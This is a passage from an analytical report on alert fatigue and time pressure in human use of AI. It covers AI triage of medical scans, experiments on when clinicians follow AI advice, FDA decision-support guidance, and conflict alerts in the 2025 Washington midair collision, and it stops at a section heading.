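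Hospitals do not appear to have an equivalent number. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, made clinical alarm safety a national goal in 2014, but the goal does not cap how many alarms a nurse may receive. McGreevey (2020) wrote that there was no comprehensive national plan against alert fatigue, and described how four institutions set up their own programmes. In October 2026, *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* still described the best number of alerts as unknown.

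By the process industry's standard, many nurses are overloaded with alarms. The two larger Swedish emergency departments had 17 or 18 monitor alarms per nurse per hour. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* cites 150 to 400 alarms per patient per day in intensive care, which is 12 to 33 an hour for a nurse with two patients.

Capping alerts would be harder in a hospital than in a refinery, where one failed pump can set off dozens of alarms and engineers can suppress most of them without losing much information. Sepsis alerts in a surge concern different patients, so suppressing one could leave somebody untreated. A safer first step would be to adopt the industry's definition of an alarm, a signal of a problem that requires the operator to act. Most of the pop-ups at Duke concerned missing data or forgotten tasks, and only about 4% were patient-safety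 alerts.

The familiar numerical standards for dispatch centres limit how long callers wait, but a centre could also use them to set a limit on prompts. In the quiet-hour example, the centre answers 94% of calls within 15 seconds without the aid and only just misses the 90% standard when the aid adds ten seconds per call. At that call rate, it could meet the standard if prompts added a little under ten seconds per call on average. At 4.5 calls a minute, it misses the standard by a wide margin even without the aid, so it has no time for prompts unless they shorten the calls.

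## AI that reorders the queue of urgent scans

Software can shorten the wait for the most urgent cases by helping staff take them first. Many hospitals do this with medical scans. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared more than 87 products that check new scans for signs of an emergency, usually one condition per product (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025, *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*). A radiologist still reads every scan and makes the diagnosis.

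The scanner sends its images to a server, where the software first checks that it can analyse that type of scan, such as a head CT. A machine-learning model then estimates whether a particular condition is present. If the condition seems to be present, the software can message the team that would treat the patient, or move the scan up the worklist, the queue of scans waiting for a radiologist. Some products show the radiologist a pop-up instead. Staff continue their normal work while the analysis runs.

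### Phone alerts for blocked brain arteries

Many strokes happen because a clot blocks an artery in the brain. If the artery is large, specialists can often pull the clot out with a catheter. Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times*, tested phone alerts for such blockages at four Houston-area hospitals. They ran a stepped-wedge trial, in which hospitals start using the alerts at different times. The order was random, except that the academic hospital went last.

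Patients with a suspected stroke already had a plain CT scan followed immediately by a scan of their arteries. Viz.ai's software took less than five minutes on average to receive and analyse the images. It then alerted the stroke team on their phones, where they could view the images and message each other. The table gives median times for the 243 patients who had the procedure, with differences adjusted for age, sex and severity.

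| | Before alerts | With alerts | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival to start of clot removal | 100 min | 88 min | −11.2 min (−18.2 to −4.2) |
| First CT scan to start of clot removal | 85 min | 72 min | −9.8 min (−16.9 to −2.6) |
| Arrival to clot-dissolving drug | 30 min | 28 min | −3.5 min (−9.1 to 2.2) |

This is roughly what we would expect, given when the alert comes in the process. It could not speed up anything before the scan, and most of the gain came afterwards. It made no clear difference to the clot-dissolving drug, which doctors can give without knowing whether a large artery is blocked. But clot removal needs specialists, nurses, anaesthesia, transport and a room, and an alert that reaches everyone at once lets them prepare at the same time.

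The trial cannot show how much of the gain came from the AI, because the hospitals got the alerts, phone images and group messaging together. Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues add that staff may have worked faster because they knew others could see how the case was going. As in Copenhagen, the result leaves out any time lost to false alerts, because the trial included only patients who had the procedure.

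Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues note that some analyses of clinical trials have found measurably less disability when patients had their clots removed 15 minutes sooner, but those trials selected their patients by strict criteria. In Houston, 42% of patients with alerts and 32% of those without were living independently after 90 days. The adjusted odds ratio was 1.3, with a confidence interval from 0.42 to 4.0, so the alerts could have helped a lot or done harm. If the true effect were a rise from 32% to 35%, a simple randomised trial would need almost 4,000 patients per group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

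Deaths fell from 31% to 13%, far more than an 11-minute difference could plausibly explain. The groups may have differed in ways that the trial did not fully capture. For instance, somewhat fewer of the later patients had a blocked internal carotid artery.

*The implementation of an artificial intelligence-based software for large vessel occlusion stroke* (Akhter, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) also reports a faster start to the procedure at another stroke centre using the same company's software. It is a before-and-after comparison, and one of its authors works for Viz.ai.

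### Pop-ups for brain haemorrhage

A similar idea did not work at the University of Alabama at Birmingham. Savage and colleagues (2024), in *Prospective Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Triage of Intracranial Hemorrhage*, tested software from another company, Aidoc, that showed radiologists a pop-up when it detected bleeding inside the skull. Radiologists read 3,716 head scans without it in May and June 2021, and 6,238 with it that autumn.

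For scans that showed a haemorrhage, the mean report turnaround time was 147.1 minutes without the software and 149.9 minutes with it (P = .11). Turnaround includes the wait for a radiologist as well as the reading, so we cannot tell from this result whether the pop-ups slowed the reading itself.

The radiologists also did not become more accurate, though their accuracy was already 99.5%. Their specificity fell from 99.8% to 99.3%, which means that in the second phase they reported about 34 haemorrhages that did not exist, compared with about ten at their earlier error rate. Some of those patients may have had unnecessary follow-up.

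Savage and colleagues suspect the pop-up may have slowed radiologists because it was separate from their worklist. According to Radiology Business' *AI triage system fails to improve radiologist performance or turnaround times*, Aidoc objected that radiologists often phone in an urgent result and finish the report later. The objection is fair, since turnaround time would not reflect a phone call made ten minutes sooner.

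The second phase was also busier, with about 95 of the study's scans arriving a day, compared with about 74 in the first. If the radiologists' whole workload grew that much, the longer queue may have offset some time saved by the software.

### Who was waiting for the alert

In Houston, the alert went straight to the people who had to act on the blockage, and they could not start until they knew about it. In Birmingham, the alert went to a radiologist, who still had to open the scan, read it and tell somebody else. That alert could help only if the scan would otherwise have waited in the queue, and emergency scans often don't wait long.

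An earlier study of Aidoc's haemorrhage software, *Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist* (2021), measured the time until someone opened each scan.

| Where the patient was | Median delay, not flagged | Median delay, flagged | Share of scans flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency department | 16 min | 14 min | 6% |
| Hospital ward | 298 min | 298 min | 41% |
| Outpatient clinic | 326 min | 35 min | 9% |

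Emergency scans had almost no queue, so moving them forward could save little time. Ward scans had a long queue, but the software flagged so many of them that a flag gave a scan little priority over the rest. The flagged ward scans may have included follow-up scans of known haemorrhages. Only outpatient scans show a large difference in waiting time between flagged and unflagged scans, and that difference overstates the time saved, because moving flagged scans forward makes the others wait longer.

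The scans that wait longest tend to be those where waiting does the least harm. In a study by Bark and colleagues, described in *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools*, the software's median time advantage was 13 minutes. The advantage was at least half an hour for only 17 of 139 patients, all with routine scans. None of the 17 later had emergency surgery or more intensive care.

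The same product can therefore save a lot of time or little to none, depending on the hour. Thompson, Fergus and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time*, studied Aidoc's software for blood clots in the lungs at one academic hospital. After the hospital installed it, the mean turnaround for scans that showed a clot fell by 22.2 minutes in working hours, from 68.9 to 46.7. On nights, weekends and holidays it fell by only 2.8 minutes, which could easily be due to chance. The study was another before-and-after comparison, and it excluded about a third of the scans because their recorded times were impossible.

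Thompson and colleagues explain the difference with a queueing model. A new scan of any kind arrived every 2.2 minutes in working hours and every 3.2 minutes otherwise, and took about six minutes to read. Three radiologists would therefore be busy about 95% of the time in working hours and 64% outside them. The model predicted savings of 29.6 and 2.1 minutes respectively, close to what the hospital saw. But this match depends on assuming three radiologists, and the hospital had no record of how many were available. With four, the predicted saving in working hours is almost zero.

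A fourth radiologist would also shorten the wait for patients without a flag. By the Erlang C formula, the mean wait would drop from about 35 minutes to between two and three. These are steady-state averages, so the real drop in a nine-hour day would be smaller.

### The patients who move back

Moving one case forward delays others, as with Seattle's ambulances. Suppose six scans are waiting for one radiologist, who takes ten minutes to read each. Scans B and F both show emergencies, but the software can detect only the one in F. The table shows how long each scan waits.

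| Scan, in order of arrival | No software | Only F flagged | D and E flagged by mistake, F correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, routine | 0 min | 10 min | 30 min |
| B, urgent but not flagged | 10 min | 20 min | 40 min |
| C, routine | 20 min | 30 min | 50 min |
| D, routine | 30 min | 40 min | 0 min |
| E, routine | 40 min | 50 min | 10 min |
| F, urgent | 50 min | 0 min | 20 min |

The total wait is 150 minutes in every column. With one correct flag, F is read 50 minutes sooner and each of the other scans ten minutes later, which is a good trade. The two false alerts cut F's gain to 30 minutes and make B wait 40 minutes instead of 20. A study that measured only patients like F would report the 30-minute saving but not B's longer wait.

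Mastrianni and colleagues at the FDA simulated this with one radiologist who takes 30 minutes per brain scan and is busy 80% of the time. Their software flags blocked arteries but not subdural haemorrhages, which are bleeds between the brain and the skull. Loosening the alert threshold saves more time for patients with a blockage until the false positive rate reaches about 20%. At that rate, patients with a haemorrhage wait up to 15 minutes longer. At higher rates, patients with a blockage save less time, and the extra wait for those with a haemorrhage grows to about 50 minutes. The 50-minute wait is an extreme case, since the average cleared product for blocked arteries has a false positive rate of about 9%.

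In the simulation, adding a second product that detects subdural haemorrhages removes that delay. But patients with a subarachnoid haemorrhage, another kind of bleed that neither product is designed to detect, then wait longer. A hospital that installs several of these products should therefore check the waits for urgent conditions that none of them covers. No clinical data yet confirm the simulation's results for several products.

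Patients also move back in the queue when the software misses the condition it is meant to find. Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues (2020), in *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence*, warn that these patients' scans go to the end of the list and can wait dangerously long. One remedy would be to move any scan to the front, flagged or not, once it has waited for a set time.

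### Chest X-rays in England and Singapore

LungIMPACT, a large randomised trial, tested list reordering on its own. Five English hospital trusts used software that checks chest X-rays ordered by family doctors for signs of lung cancer and other problems. Radiologists could see the software's findings every day, but it moved suspicious X-rays up the list only on randomly chosen days. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 93,326 X-rays.

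| Median time from X-ray | No reordering | Reordering |
|---|---|---|
| To the report | 47.0 hours | 34.1 hours |
| To a CT scan, if within 14 days | 8 days | 8 days |
| To a lung cancer diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days |
| To the start of cancer treatment | 72.5 days | 76 days |

Only the first difference was statistically significant. Reports came 13 hours sooner, but that is little more than 1% of the time to diagnosis. Even if diagnosis had also come 13 hours sooner, the trial would not have detected the change, because it was designed to detect a ten-day difference. Most of the delay came later, while patients waited for CT scans and appointments.

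In an earlier trial by some of the same researchers, Woznitza, Ghimire and colleagues' *Impact of radiographer immediate reporting of X-rays of the chest* (2022), radiographers reported the X-ray immediately and could also send the patient for a CT scan the same day. The median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32, though the size of that effect is uncertain because there were only 49 cancers. In LungIMPACT, only 172 CT scans took place on the day of the X-ray, split almost evenly between days with and without reordering.

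In LungIMPACT, some of the delay may have come from X-rays that the software marked as abnormal but the radiologist or radiographer reported as normal. This happened for 53 of the 558 patients with lung cancer. Their median time to diagnosis was 106 days, compared with 38 days when both considered the X-ray abnormal. Some of these cancers may not have been visible, and the investigators know of only a few definite errors. Checking every disagreement would be a lot of work. The software and the report disagreed on 30% of all X-rays, and experts found nothing that needed action in about four-fifths of the disagreements they reviewed.

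LungIMPACT is compatible with the Houston result, since a stroke team can act within minutes of an alert. But it makes a faster report much weaker evidence that patients get faster care. The same caution applies to other recent results, such as *Real-World Impact of an AI-Driven Teleradiology Workflow for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, a retrospective study that reports shorter diagnostic delays at emergency sites that send their scans to remote radiologists.

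AI can also shorten the whole queue if it makes each scan quicker to report. *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in Singapore that combined a reordered list with software that drafted reports from the AI's findings. Eight radiologists reported 1,054 chest X-rays without either tool, then again with both at least four weeks later. The median time per report fell from two minutes to 32 seconds. Turnaround time fell most for critical X-rays, but it also fell by 89% for normal ones, which reordering alone would have delayed.

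Those turnaround times start when a reporting session begins, so they are not patients' actual waits. The radiologists had also seen the same X-rays before, which may have made them faster. With the software, they spent a median of 12 seconds on a normal X-ray. Sridharan and colleagues did not test whether the reports stayed as accurate, so some of the time saved may have come from less checking.

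## Experiments with AI advice against the clock

The radiologists in Singapore reported X-rays much faster with AI, but the study did not test whether their reports were still accurate. An experiment that measures both speed and accuracy can help show whether people became faster at deciding or only checked less. Most such experiments use games or reconstructed cases, because it would be unethical to give a doctor wrong advice about a real patient.

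### Trauma decisions under a countdown

When a badly injured child reaches a trauma centre, the team leader listens to reports from the paramedics and the examining doctor, and must quickly decide whether the child needs a blood transfusion or brain surgery. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, built an online version of this task for 35 clinicians from six US hospital systems. Each clinician worked through 12 cases adapted from real records and chosen because it was hard to tell whether the child needed one of the two treatments. A recorded voice presented each case in about 90 seconds, and the clinicians had to answer no later than 30 seconds after it ended.

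In three cases, the clinicians had no AI. In another three, a display summarised the findings as the voice mentioned them and highlighted the abnormal ones. In the remaining six, the display also recommended for or against each treatment once the recording ended. The researchers simulated the AI and deliberately made a quarter of its recommendations wrong.

The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with recommendations as with no AI (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70). They were 1.26 times as high with the summary alone (0.79 to 1.98), which could easily be chance. The two displays did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not establish that recommendations are better than a summary.

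Neither display measurably changed how long the clinicians took. This is encouraging, but their timing depended largely on the recording. They could answer while the recorded voice was still speaking, and they gave most of their final answers before it finished.

Those early answers also cast some doubt on the benefit of the recommendations. The two AI displays worked the same way until the recording ended, but among the final answers clinicians chose before then, 64% were right in the cases with recommendations and 55% in the cases with the summary alone. The 64% leaves out 16 wrong early answers that clinicians corrected after seeing a recommendation, but counting them as wrong lowers the figure only to about 61%. Some of the advantage therefore seems to have arisen before any recommendation appeared, perhaps by chance or because the cases differed.

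In 134 of the 408 decisions with a recommendation, clinicians had answered and moved on to the next case before the advice appeared. A real system would have much the same problem as the Copenhagen model, because it would receive information about the patient at the same time as the team, or later. It could give its advice sooner, but with less information it would be wrong more often.

*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2025) studied pathologists who received AI advice. They saw 71 wrong recommendations and still gave the right answer in 36 of those decisions. In 29 of the 36, they had chosen the right answer before seeing the advice and kept it. In another 26 decisions, they had already chosen the wrong answer and the advice agreed with it. The paper calls this false confirmation and suggests that time pressure may make its effects worse.

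The clinicians disagreed about whether they wanted recommendations from the AI. Eighteen said they had considered them and 12 said they had ignored them. Some feared legal trouble if they overrode the AI and the patient did badly. A hospital that wants staff to dismiss bad advice quickly should settle the legal question before an emergency.

### Advice before or after a first answer

The trauma recommendations came late, so clinicians mostly used them to check decisions they had already made. A designer can instead show the advice at the start. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) used an online game to compare advice shown at the start with advice shown after an initial decision. The 316 players prescribed medicines to sick aliens using a set of logical rules. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time,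 a valid but second-best one 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time. Only some players had countdown timers, with a recommended time of one minute per alien.

The best medicine scored 1 and a second-best one scored 0.5. The last column gives the share of wrong or second-best recommendations that players with timers followed.

| | Score, no timers | Time per alien, no timers | Score, timers | Time per alien, timers | Poor advice followed, timers |
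|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66 | 86 s | 0.51 | 44 s | – |
| Advice first | 0.77 | 76 s | 0.74 | 41 s | 59% |
| Own answer first, then advice | 0.79 | 79 s | 0.76 | 55 s | 44% |

Whether players saw the AI's advice before or after giving their own answer made little difference without timers. With timers, players who saw the advice first were 14 seconds faster per alien than those who had to answer first, and scored almost as well. At that pace they would treat about 88 aliens an hour instead of 65, which would matter a great deal if aliens were waiting for treatment. The players who saw the advice first were barely faster than players with no AI, but far more accurate.

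Time pressure also made players less critical of the AI's advice. Those who saw the advice first followed 41% of the poor recommendations without timers and 59% with them. Their scores held up because the advice was worth 0.70 on average, well above the 0.51 that hurried players scored alone. If the AI had been worse than the players, following it this readily would probably have lowered their scores.

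More time helps people reject bad advice that they see at the start. In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) asked 47 people to predict whether students would pass a class, showing them an AI's prediction from the beginning. They told participants that the AI was 85% accurate, but reversed its correct prediction in eight of the 36 cases, choosing cases where participants had learned enough to notice the error. Participants rejected 48% of these wrong predictions when they had 10 seconds per case and 67% when they had 25. The direction of the effect is fairly clear but its size is not, since the confidence interval for the increase runs from about 1.5 to 27 percentage points.

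Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people followed the AI more often when they had longer to make their final decision. This seems to contradict findings that people follow AI more often when they have less time, but participants in this study had answered for themselves before they saw the advice, and they tended to stick to their first answers.

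Anchoring can explain both results. People start from the first answer and adjust it too little, especially when they are short of time. In Rastogi's experiment that answer came from the AI, and in Cao's it was the participant's own. A hurried person who sees the advice first is more likely to keep the AI's mistakes, while one who answers first is more likely to keep their own. The better order depends on whether the person or the AI makes fewer mistakes on that kind of case under pressure.

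Whether people should see the advice first or answer first may also depend on the person. In an exploratory analysis, Swaroop and colleagues split their players by how often they followed poor advice. On hard puzzles with timers, the half who followed it more often scored 55% when they saw the advice first and 70% when they had to answer first. The other half did about equally well either way, so for them the extra step mostly wasted time. Players' behaviour in the first ten minutes predicted which half they would belong to in the next ten, so software could in principle adapt to each user.

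In an earlier experiment by the same team, 159 players alternated between rounds with and without timers. After their first timed round, they stayed fast even in untimed rounds. If clinicians are similar, a surge in patients could leave them rushing into quieter hours. But the players were members of the public, nobody's life was at stake, and all the information they needed was on the screen, so the result is only a reason to look for the same effect in hospitals.

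### Two more minutes with GPT-4

Language models can give advice that is much longer than the name of a recommended medicine, and reading it takes time. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 92 US physicians to work with or without GPT-4 on written cases based on real patients. The questions were about what to do next, such as how to follow up a lung nodule found by chance on a scan. Both groups could use their normal reference sources. They had an hour to complete up to five cases and were told to put quality before quantity.

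| | With GPT-4 | Without GPT-4 | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 43.0% | 35.7% | +6.5 points (2.7 to 10.2) |
| Time per case | 13.4 min | 11.5 min | +119 s (17 to 221) |
| Cases completed | 178 | 197 | – |

The scoring guides listed every reasonable suggestion that a panel of experts could agree on, and nobody was likely to mention them all, so the low scores do not mean that the physicians did badly.

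Slowing down might by itself have improved the physicians' answers. The version published in *Nature Medicine*, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, tests this by adjusting for the time spent on each case, which leaves a gain of 5.4 points. Each extra minute was associated with only 0.6 more points, so two extra minutes would account for little more than one point of the original 6.5-point gain. Answer length seems to matter more, since longer answers scored higher and adjusting for length reduces the gain to 3.7 points.

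GPT-4 working alone scored 43.7%, about the same as the physicians who used it, so their effort to judge and adapt its advice brought no measurable improvement. The scoring could hardly have detected one, because a major reason to check advice is to remove mistakes, and the graders gave points for good suggestions without deducting any for bad ones. A separate rating of possible harm found little difference between the physicians who used GPT-4 and those who didn't, with severe harm possible in 7.7% of responses with GPT-4 and 7.5% without.

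Two extra minutes are worth spending on a better plan when the decision can wait until the afternoon. The trial does not show how physicians would use a language model while a patient's blood pressure was collapsing. They might read only the first line of its answer, or not open the model at all.

An earlier trial by Goh and colleagues tested diagnosis instead, and did not find the same slowdown. Its 50 physicians had a median score of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion*, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have gained little from GPT-4 because they dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, the same kind of anchoring as in Cao's experiment, but the trial did not test this. Another review, *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, suggests that the two trials' results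 could also differ because of the tasks, the scoring or the information available to the physicians.

GPT-4 is now several generations old, and current models probably give better advice on cases like these, but better advice is no quicker to check. If errors are rarer, each minute of checking catches fewer of them, and busy people have more reason to stop checking.

### When checking is cheaper than deciding

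Suppose someone reads and checks a piece of advice, follows it if it passes, and otherwise starts again alone. The advice saves time on average only if:

Time to read and check < (1 − share of advice that fails the check) × time to decide alone

If deciding alone takes 60 seconds and a fifth of the advice fails, the advice saves time on average only if the person can read and check it in less than 48 seconds. If half of it fails, the limit is 30 seconds. A check that repeats the whole decision takes at least 60 seconds, so it can't save time even if the advice is always right.

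Some answers are much easier to check than to find. In the alien game, the AI's explanation named the symptom that led to its recommendation, so players could quickly check whether a medicine would work by tracing one rule instead of all of them. To find out whether it was the best medicine, they still had to work through the alternatives. Swaroop and colleagues included second-best medicines partly because people could easily confirm that one would work and stop there. Air traffic controllers have a similar problem when they check a computed solution to a conflict.

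Checking the AI's trauma recommendations was no easier than deciding without them, because a surgeon judging whether a child needs blood has to weigh the same injuries, vital signs and examination findings either way. A recommendation could still be useful as a second opinion, but a surgeon who saved much time by using it would probably be skipping part of the assessment.

Skipping the check always saves time but lets errors through. Rastogi and colleagues found that with 15 more seconds per case, participants rejected 19 more of every 100 wrong predictions. If an AI is wrong in one case out of ten, giving people 15 more seconds on each of 100 cases takes 25 minutes and catches about two more errors. By this rough estimate, the extra time is worth it if a missed error does more harm than about 13 minutes of delay. That is obviously true of a missed cardiac arrest, but not of a slightly wrong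 priority for a sprained ankle.

Extra time catches more errors if people spend it where errors are most likely. If half of the errors fall among the 20 cases in which the AI is least confident, spending 15 more seconds on each of those cases takes five minutes and catches about one error. Rastogi and colleagues tried this approach in a second experiment, giving participants 25 seconds for low-confidence predictions and 10 for the rest. Overall accuracy was about the same as when they divided the time equally or at random, but participants who also saw the AI's confidence got better at rejecting wrong predictions made with low confidence. The method's weakness is that people have the least time to check mistakes the AI makes with high confidence.

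Designers can also add an explanation, or make people commit to an answer before they see the advice. Mastrianni and colleagues cite some studies in which explanations reduced over-reliance and others in which they increased it. Requiring people to answer first makes them less likely to accept advice, whether good or bad, and they tend to find such systems less useful.

Answering before seeing the AI's advice does not always take longer. Swaroop and colleagues cite a study of medical images by Fogliato and colleagues in which the order made no difference to the time spent. They also cite a study by Levy and colleagues in which people labelling clinical notes spent longer on the cases where the AI was wrong but were still less accurate on them. Spending longer on a case is therefore weak evidence that someone has checked it successfully.

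### The FDA on urgent software

Having time to check advice also matters legally in the United States. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, a decision aid for clinicians that meets four criteria does not count as a medical device and is exempt from the FDA's device rules. The fourth criterion requires the aid to let clinicians review the basis of its recommendations themselves, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

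In its current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the FDA says that software for urgent decisions fails this criterion. According to the transcript in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), this is because a clinician is "unlikely to have sufficient time to independently review the basis of the recommendation". The FDA adds that urgency increases automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion. A clinician may then follow wrong advice, or fail to act because no prompt appeared.

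The FDA revised its guidance on clinical decision support software on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the new version keeps many of the 2022 policies and is not a fundamental move towards deregulation. The revision relaxes the third criterion, under which an aid should offer options instead of a single answer. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against an aid that gives one answer if only one option is clinically appropriate and the aid meets the other criteria.

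Urgent aids do not benefit from this. The 2022 guidance had treated urgency as a matter for the third criterion, but the FDA now considers it only under the fourth, which it did not relax. At a public briefing in March, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), staff illustrated the difference with pairs of similar products:

| The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | The FDA regulates as a device |
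|---|---|
| Predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems | Predicts the risk for the next 24 hours |
| Suggests a course of care for chronic back pain | Suggests one for acute back pain after an injury |

An alarm that searches patients' records for signs of sepsis or stroke is also a device. Being classed as a device does not keep such products off the market. Many hospitals use scan-sorting software, which is a regulated device.

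The guidance does not define urgency in minutes or hours. FDA staff said that a prediction of harm within 24 hours does not always fail the fourth criterion, and that use in acute care does not by itself make software a device. A language model can also meet the criterion if it gives clinicians enough information to review the basis of its advice.

The experiments mostly support the FDA's reasoning. Hurried players followed more poor recommendations when they saw the advice first, and Rastogi's participants rejected fewer wrong predictions when they had less time. The trauma clinicians resisted wrong advice about half the time, but usually because they had already reached the right answer. Very few changed their minds after reviewing the advice.

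A developer could measure whether clinicians have time to review an aid's reasoning by timing their reviews and comparing the results with the time they have in practice. The guidance mentions that developers may need usability tests, but FDA staff said they had no specific recommendations for what those tests should show.

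## Conflict alerts and the 2025 Washington air collision

The trauma clinicians and game players knew they were in an experiment. Air traffic control researchers can study real alerts, because radar and radio recordings show what each aircraft did and when the controller spoke. Recordings also show what a controller at Washington's Reagan National Airport did in the 26 seconds between a conflict alert and the collision of an airliner with an army helicopter on 29 January 2025.

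### How a conflict alert works

A conflict alert is software that warns a controller when radar data suggest that two aircraft are dangerously close or soon will be. It follows fixed rules and does not use machine learning. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes the Washington tower's version in its final report on the collision, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026). The software sounds a tone, flashes "CA" beside both aircraft on the radar display and adds them to a list. Three algorithms separately check for conflicts between aircraft flying straight, conflicts involving a manoeuvre, and aircraft that are already close. The controller gets the same signal whichever algorithm triggers it.

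The straight-line calculation is the easiest to follow. Let **r** be the position of one aircraft relative to the other, and **v** its relative velocity. If neither aircraft turns or changes speed, they will be closest after a time *t*, at a distance *d*:

*t* = −(**r** · **v**) ÷ |**v**|²

*d* = |**r** + **v***t*|

In a simplified system, the alert goes off when *d* is below a set minimum and *t* is shorter than the look-ahead time, which is how far ahead the software projects. When two aircraft are closing at 200 knots, the gap between them shrinks by one nautical mile every 18 seconds. If they are on course to collide, a 20-second look-ahead triggers the alert when they are 1.1 nautical miles apart, and a 40-second look-ahead triggers it at 2.2 nautical miles.

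The extra warning is useful only if the projection is right, and aircraft near an airport turn often. The table shows the error in a straight-line projection when an aircraft flying at 140 knots begins an ordinary turn of three degrees a second.

| Look-ahead | Error in the predicted position |
|---|---|
| 10 s | 600 ft |
| 20 s | 2,400 ft |
| 40 s | 8,700 ft (1.4 nautical miles) |

A longer look-ahead produces more unnecessary alerts. Doubling it roughly quadruples the error, and at 40 seconds the software can predict a collision between aircraft that will pass more than a mile apart, as with the curved parallel approaches that Ruskin and colleagues describe. A longer look-ahead also catches more conflicts that the controller or pilots were about to resolve.

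With a short look-ahead, even a correct alert can come too late. Suppose the controller needs 5 seconds to finish a radio exchange and 5 to speak a warning, the pilot needs 5 to react, and the aircraft needs 10 to move clear. That takes 25 seconds, so a 20-second look-ahead is too short, even if it gives few false alerts. A 40-second look-ahead leaves 15 seconds to check the alert. When the radio is busy, the first step takes longer, which leaves less time for checking.

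### Do false alerts slow controllers down?

In 2007, Allendoerfer and colleagues at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, analysed how controllers responded to 607 of these alerts from 5 en route centres and 17 facilities that handle traffic near airports. The NTSB's chairwoman summarised the results in testimony that gave Congress the analysis section of the collision report (Homendy, in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*). Near airports, controllers did not respond to 44% of the alerts. The testimony incorrectly calls this a majority, although the 62% that Ruskin and colleagues cite for en route airspace would be one. No operational errors occurred in the cases without a response. In 67% of the cases where controllers did act, they did so before the alert.

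By the testimony's estimate, 81% to 87% of conflict alerts are nuisance alerts. That range seems to come from adding the alerts that drew no response to those that came after the controller had acted. Near airports, 44% of alerts drew no response and two-thirds of the other 56% came after the controller had acted, for a total of just over 81%. In en route airspace, where 62% drew no response, the same calculation gives about 87%.

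If so, the estimate counts an alert about a real danger as a nuisance when the controller had already dealt with the danger. That would mean alerts could have led controllers to act sooner in at most one case in five. But the estimate does not measure whether the unneeded alerts make controllers slower or less likely to respond when an alert matters.

Wickens and colleagues (2009) tested for this "cry wolf" effect in 495 conflict alerts from US en route centres, where 45% of the alerts were false, from 28% at one centre to 58% at another. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that the additional unanswered alerts were true or that these controllers responded more slowly. They often changed an aircraft's course before the alert appeared. Like the staff in the Swedish emergency departments, they seem to have known which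 alerts could wait.

This is fairly good evidence against a general cry-wolf effect, but it has two limits. Centres differ in their traffic and staff as well as in their false alerts, and those differences could hide an effect. Even at the worst centre, about 42% of alerts were true, so controllers had good reason to keep checking them. By contrast, a study of West African upper airspace classified 313 of 315 alerts as false, so a controller there who ignored every alert would be right more than 99% of the time. Wickens's results cannot show how people respond when so few alerts are true.

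Tower controllers may also depend on alerts more than en route controllers do. They divide their attention between the window, the radar display and the radio, and aircraft near a runway can get close to each other within seconds.

### One controller, two positions

The airliner, American Airlines flight 5342, was a regional jet with 64 people on board. The helicopter, an army Black Hawk with a crew of three, was flying south along the Potomac on a published helicopter route that passed under the approach to runway 33. If both pilots followed the published heights exactly, a helicopter over the river's eastern shore would pass about 75 feet below a landing aircraft.

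The tower relied on visual separation to keep such aircraft apart. Under visual separation, a pilot reports seeing the other aircraft and takes responsibility for avoiding it. The procedure lets controllers handle more traffic because they do not have to hold helicopters or send landing aircraft around.

The tower had separate positions for controlling airplanes and helicopters, but one controller was working both that evening. According to Soper (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, the positions had been combined for more than five hours. The tower's rules on the helicopter position had weakened. Under the 2016 rules, the position "must be open" during certain hours, but by 2024 it only "should normally" be separate.

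The tower was below its target staffing level, but the NTSB concluded that enough people were present to split the positions. Some controllers preferred to combine them because one person then knew about all the traffic and did not have to coordinate with a colleague. However, combining positions leaves less spare capacity for a surge in traffic.

The controller later said he had felt "a little overwhelmed" 10 to 15 minutes before the collision, when he was handling 10 aircraft. He had thought about asking for the positions to be split, but one helicopter left and the traffic seemed manageable. About 90 seconds before the collision, he was handling 12 aircraft. If the positions had been split, one controller would have had seven airplanes and another five helicopters.

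In the last two minutes, the controller and the aircraft exchanged 29 radio transmissions, or about one every four seconds. At that rate, the time it takes to read an alert matters less than the time it takes to find a gap in the conversation.

### The last two minutes

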